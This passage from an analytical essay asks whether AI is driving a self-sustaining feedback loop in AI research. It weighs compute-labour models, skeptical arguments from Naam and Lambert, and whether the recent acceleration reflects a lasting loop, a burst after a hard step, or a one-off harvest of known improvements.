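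Research also needs chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same chips, multiplying output by 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take 3.5 times the output, and Kwa thinks that much output would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

The eightfold figure is the weak point. In a trial from early 2025, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task. If that ratio still holds, the increase in code is 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra length. Under Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps least with the most important code, researcher output would then be 1.84 to 2.08 times as high, and research about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, because it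 is now easy or fun to write.

The code figures suggest a speed-up of perhaps 1.4 to 1.8, close to METR's estimates from test scores. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exponent of 0.55 assumes that extra labour is useful. At a hard step, eight times as much code might bring no progress. Only results can show whether the extra code helps. They do show at least some acceleration, so AI research as a whole is not at the kind of hard step where extra labour is wasted.

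### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this leads to an explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's estimate corresponds to a multiplication factor of 0.1 to 0.2 in the nuclear reactor analogy, where a factor of 1 keeps the reaction going. An improvement worth 1 unit leads to further improvements worth 0.1 to 0.2 units, those lead to another 0.01 to 0.04, and so on. In total, AI would add 11% to 25% to the gains from each improvement, which is useful but far too little for an explosion.

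Naam argues that AI's impressive test scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. He says that real research is harder than the tests, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

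The argument about resources is weaker than it sounds, because whether returns diminish depends on the units. Suppose an AI system gains ten points on some index each time its developer spends ten times as much. Measured in points, returns to spending diminish sharply. But if every ten points let the system do ten times as much useful research, the loop exactly sustains itself. The loop therefore depends on how much more research a higher-scoring system can do, which an index of test scores does not measure.

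In September, before METR and OpenAI published their results, Naam wrote in a heading that there were no signs of acceleration. That now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic's test scores and OpenAI's loss. His main claim holds up better. A single large increase in research labour can double the pace of progress even if the feedback loop is weak, and none of the new evidence measures how much research each further improvement adds.

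Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on training language models, lists three conditions for an intelligence explosion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). AI must be able to keep producing its own successors, each successor must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it goes. He thinks friction will prevent all three from being met, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

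Lambert's main example of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as the loss of a small model, but adding more agents brings more repetition. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a better score often doesn't make a model more useful. Lambert says that in training after pretraining, over 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

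Neither of the new results weakens this argument much. The loss is the kind of single number that Lambert expects agents to lower, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic observed in April 2026 that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. On the other hand, OpenAI reports that models with a lower loss began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, so in this case a lower loss did accompany an ability that people value. But mathematics also has clear answers, and Lambert could reasonably reply that designing the next model does not.

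### A loop, a burst or a harvest

Three processes could have produced a year of unusually fast progress. One is a lasting feedback loop, in which each improvement helps to find the next. Another is a burst of easy gains after researchers get past a single hard step. The third is a one-time boost, in which AI makes it easy to carry out many small improvements that people already knew about but had no time to make.

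A burst of progress after a hard step fits OpenAI's loss best. The company made almost no progress in pretraining for nearly three years and then improved it rapidly with several models in a row, roughly as expected if easy steps had been stuck behind a hard one. But it may not have been a hard step for the whole field. If gw is right, OpenAI's difficulty was partly in getting larger runs to work, and some of the later speed came from chips and ideas that had accumulated in the meantime. The burst explains Anthropic's acceleration less well, unless nostalgebraist is right that the acceleration came from learning to train reasoning models.

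We would expect a harvest from agents that write code quickly but have few new ideas. Suppose a laboratory has a backlog of 100 known improvements, each of which would raise efficiency by 1%. Every year its researchers think of 20 more and have time to carry out 20, so efficiency rises by 22% a year. Agents then clear the backlog in one year along with the 20 new ideas, and efficiency rises 3.3-fold. The next year only 20 new ideas are available, and growth drops back to 22%. The agents in the language-model speedrun behaved much like this, combining known methods well but stalling without new human records.

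METR judges that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration and that there is no obvious obstacle to more. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but AI would also have caused the acceleration if it were only clearing a backlog of improvements. The difference is whether AI is also adding to the backlog, and neither company has published a measurement of that.

The three explanations make different predictions:

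| Explanation | 2027 | The following two or three years | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loop | Progress becomes clearly more than twice as fast as in 2024–25, even if chips grow no faster | The pace keeps rising until the loop meets a ceiling, a shortage or a hard step | The pace levels off while AI takes over more of the research |
| Burst after a hard step | Loss keeps falling quickly while easy gains last | A new plateau, of a length nobody can predict | Several laboratories speed up together without any common breakthrough |
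| One-off harvest | Progress stays fast while the backlog lasts | The pace falls back towards the old one, or below it | AI supplies new ideas as fast as it uses up old ones |

Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be strong evidence that AI is doing more than working through old ideas, but the speedup could still be temporary.

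Faster progress in 2027 won't be decisive either, because two other things will speed it up. Laboratories are adding chips, and Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year multiplies research input by 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. AI is also taking over a growing share of the work, which makes research faster until there is nothing left to take over, whatever the value of *r*. With Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the loop on its own shortens each doubling by only about 3%, so after full automation it would take ten doublings to make progress 1.4 times as fast, and a weak but real loop could be hard to distinguish from steady progress for years.
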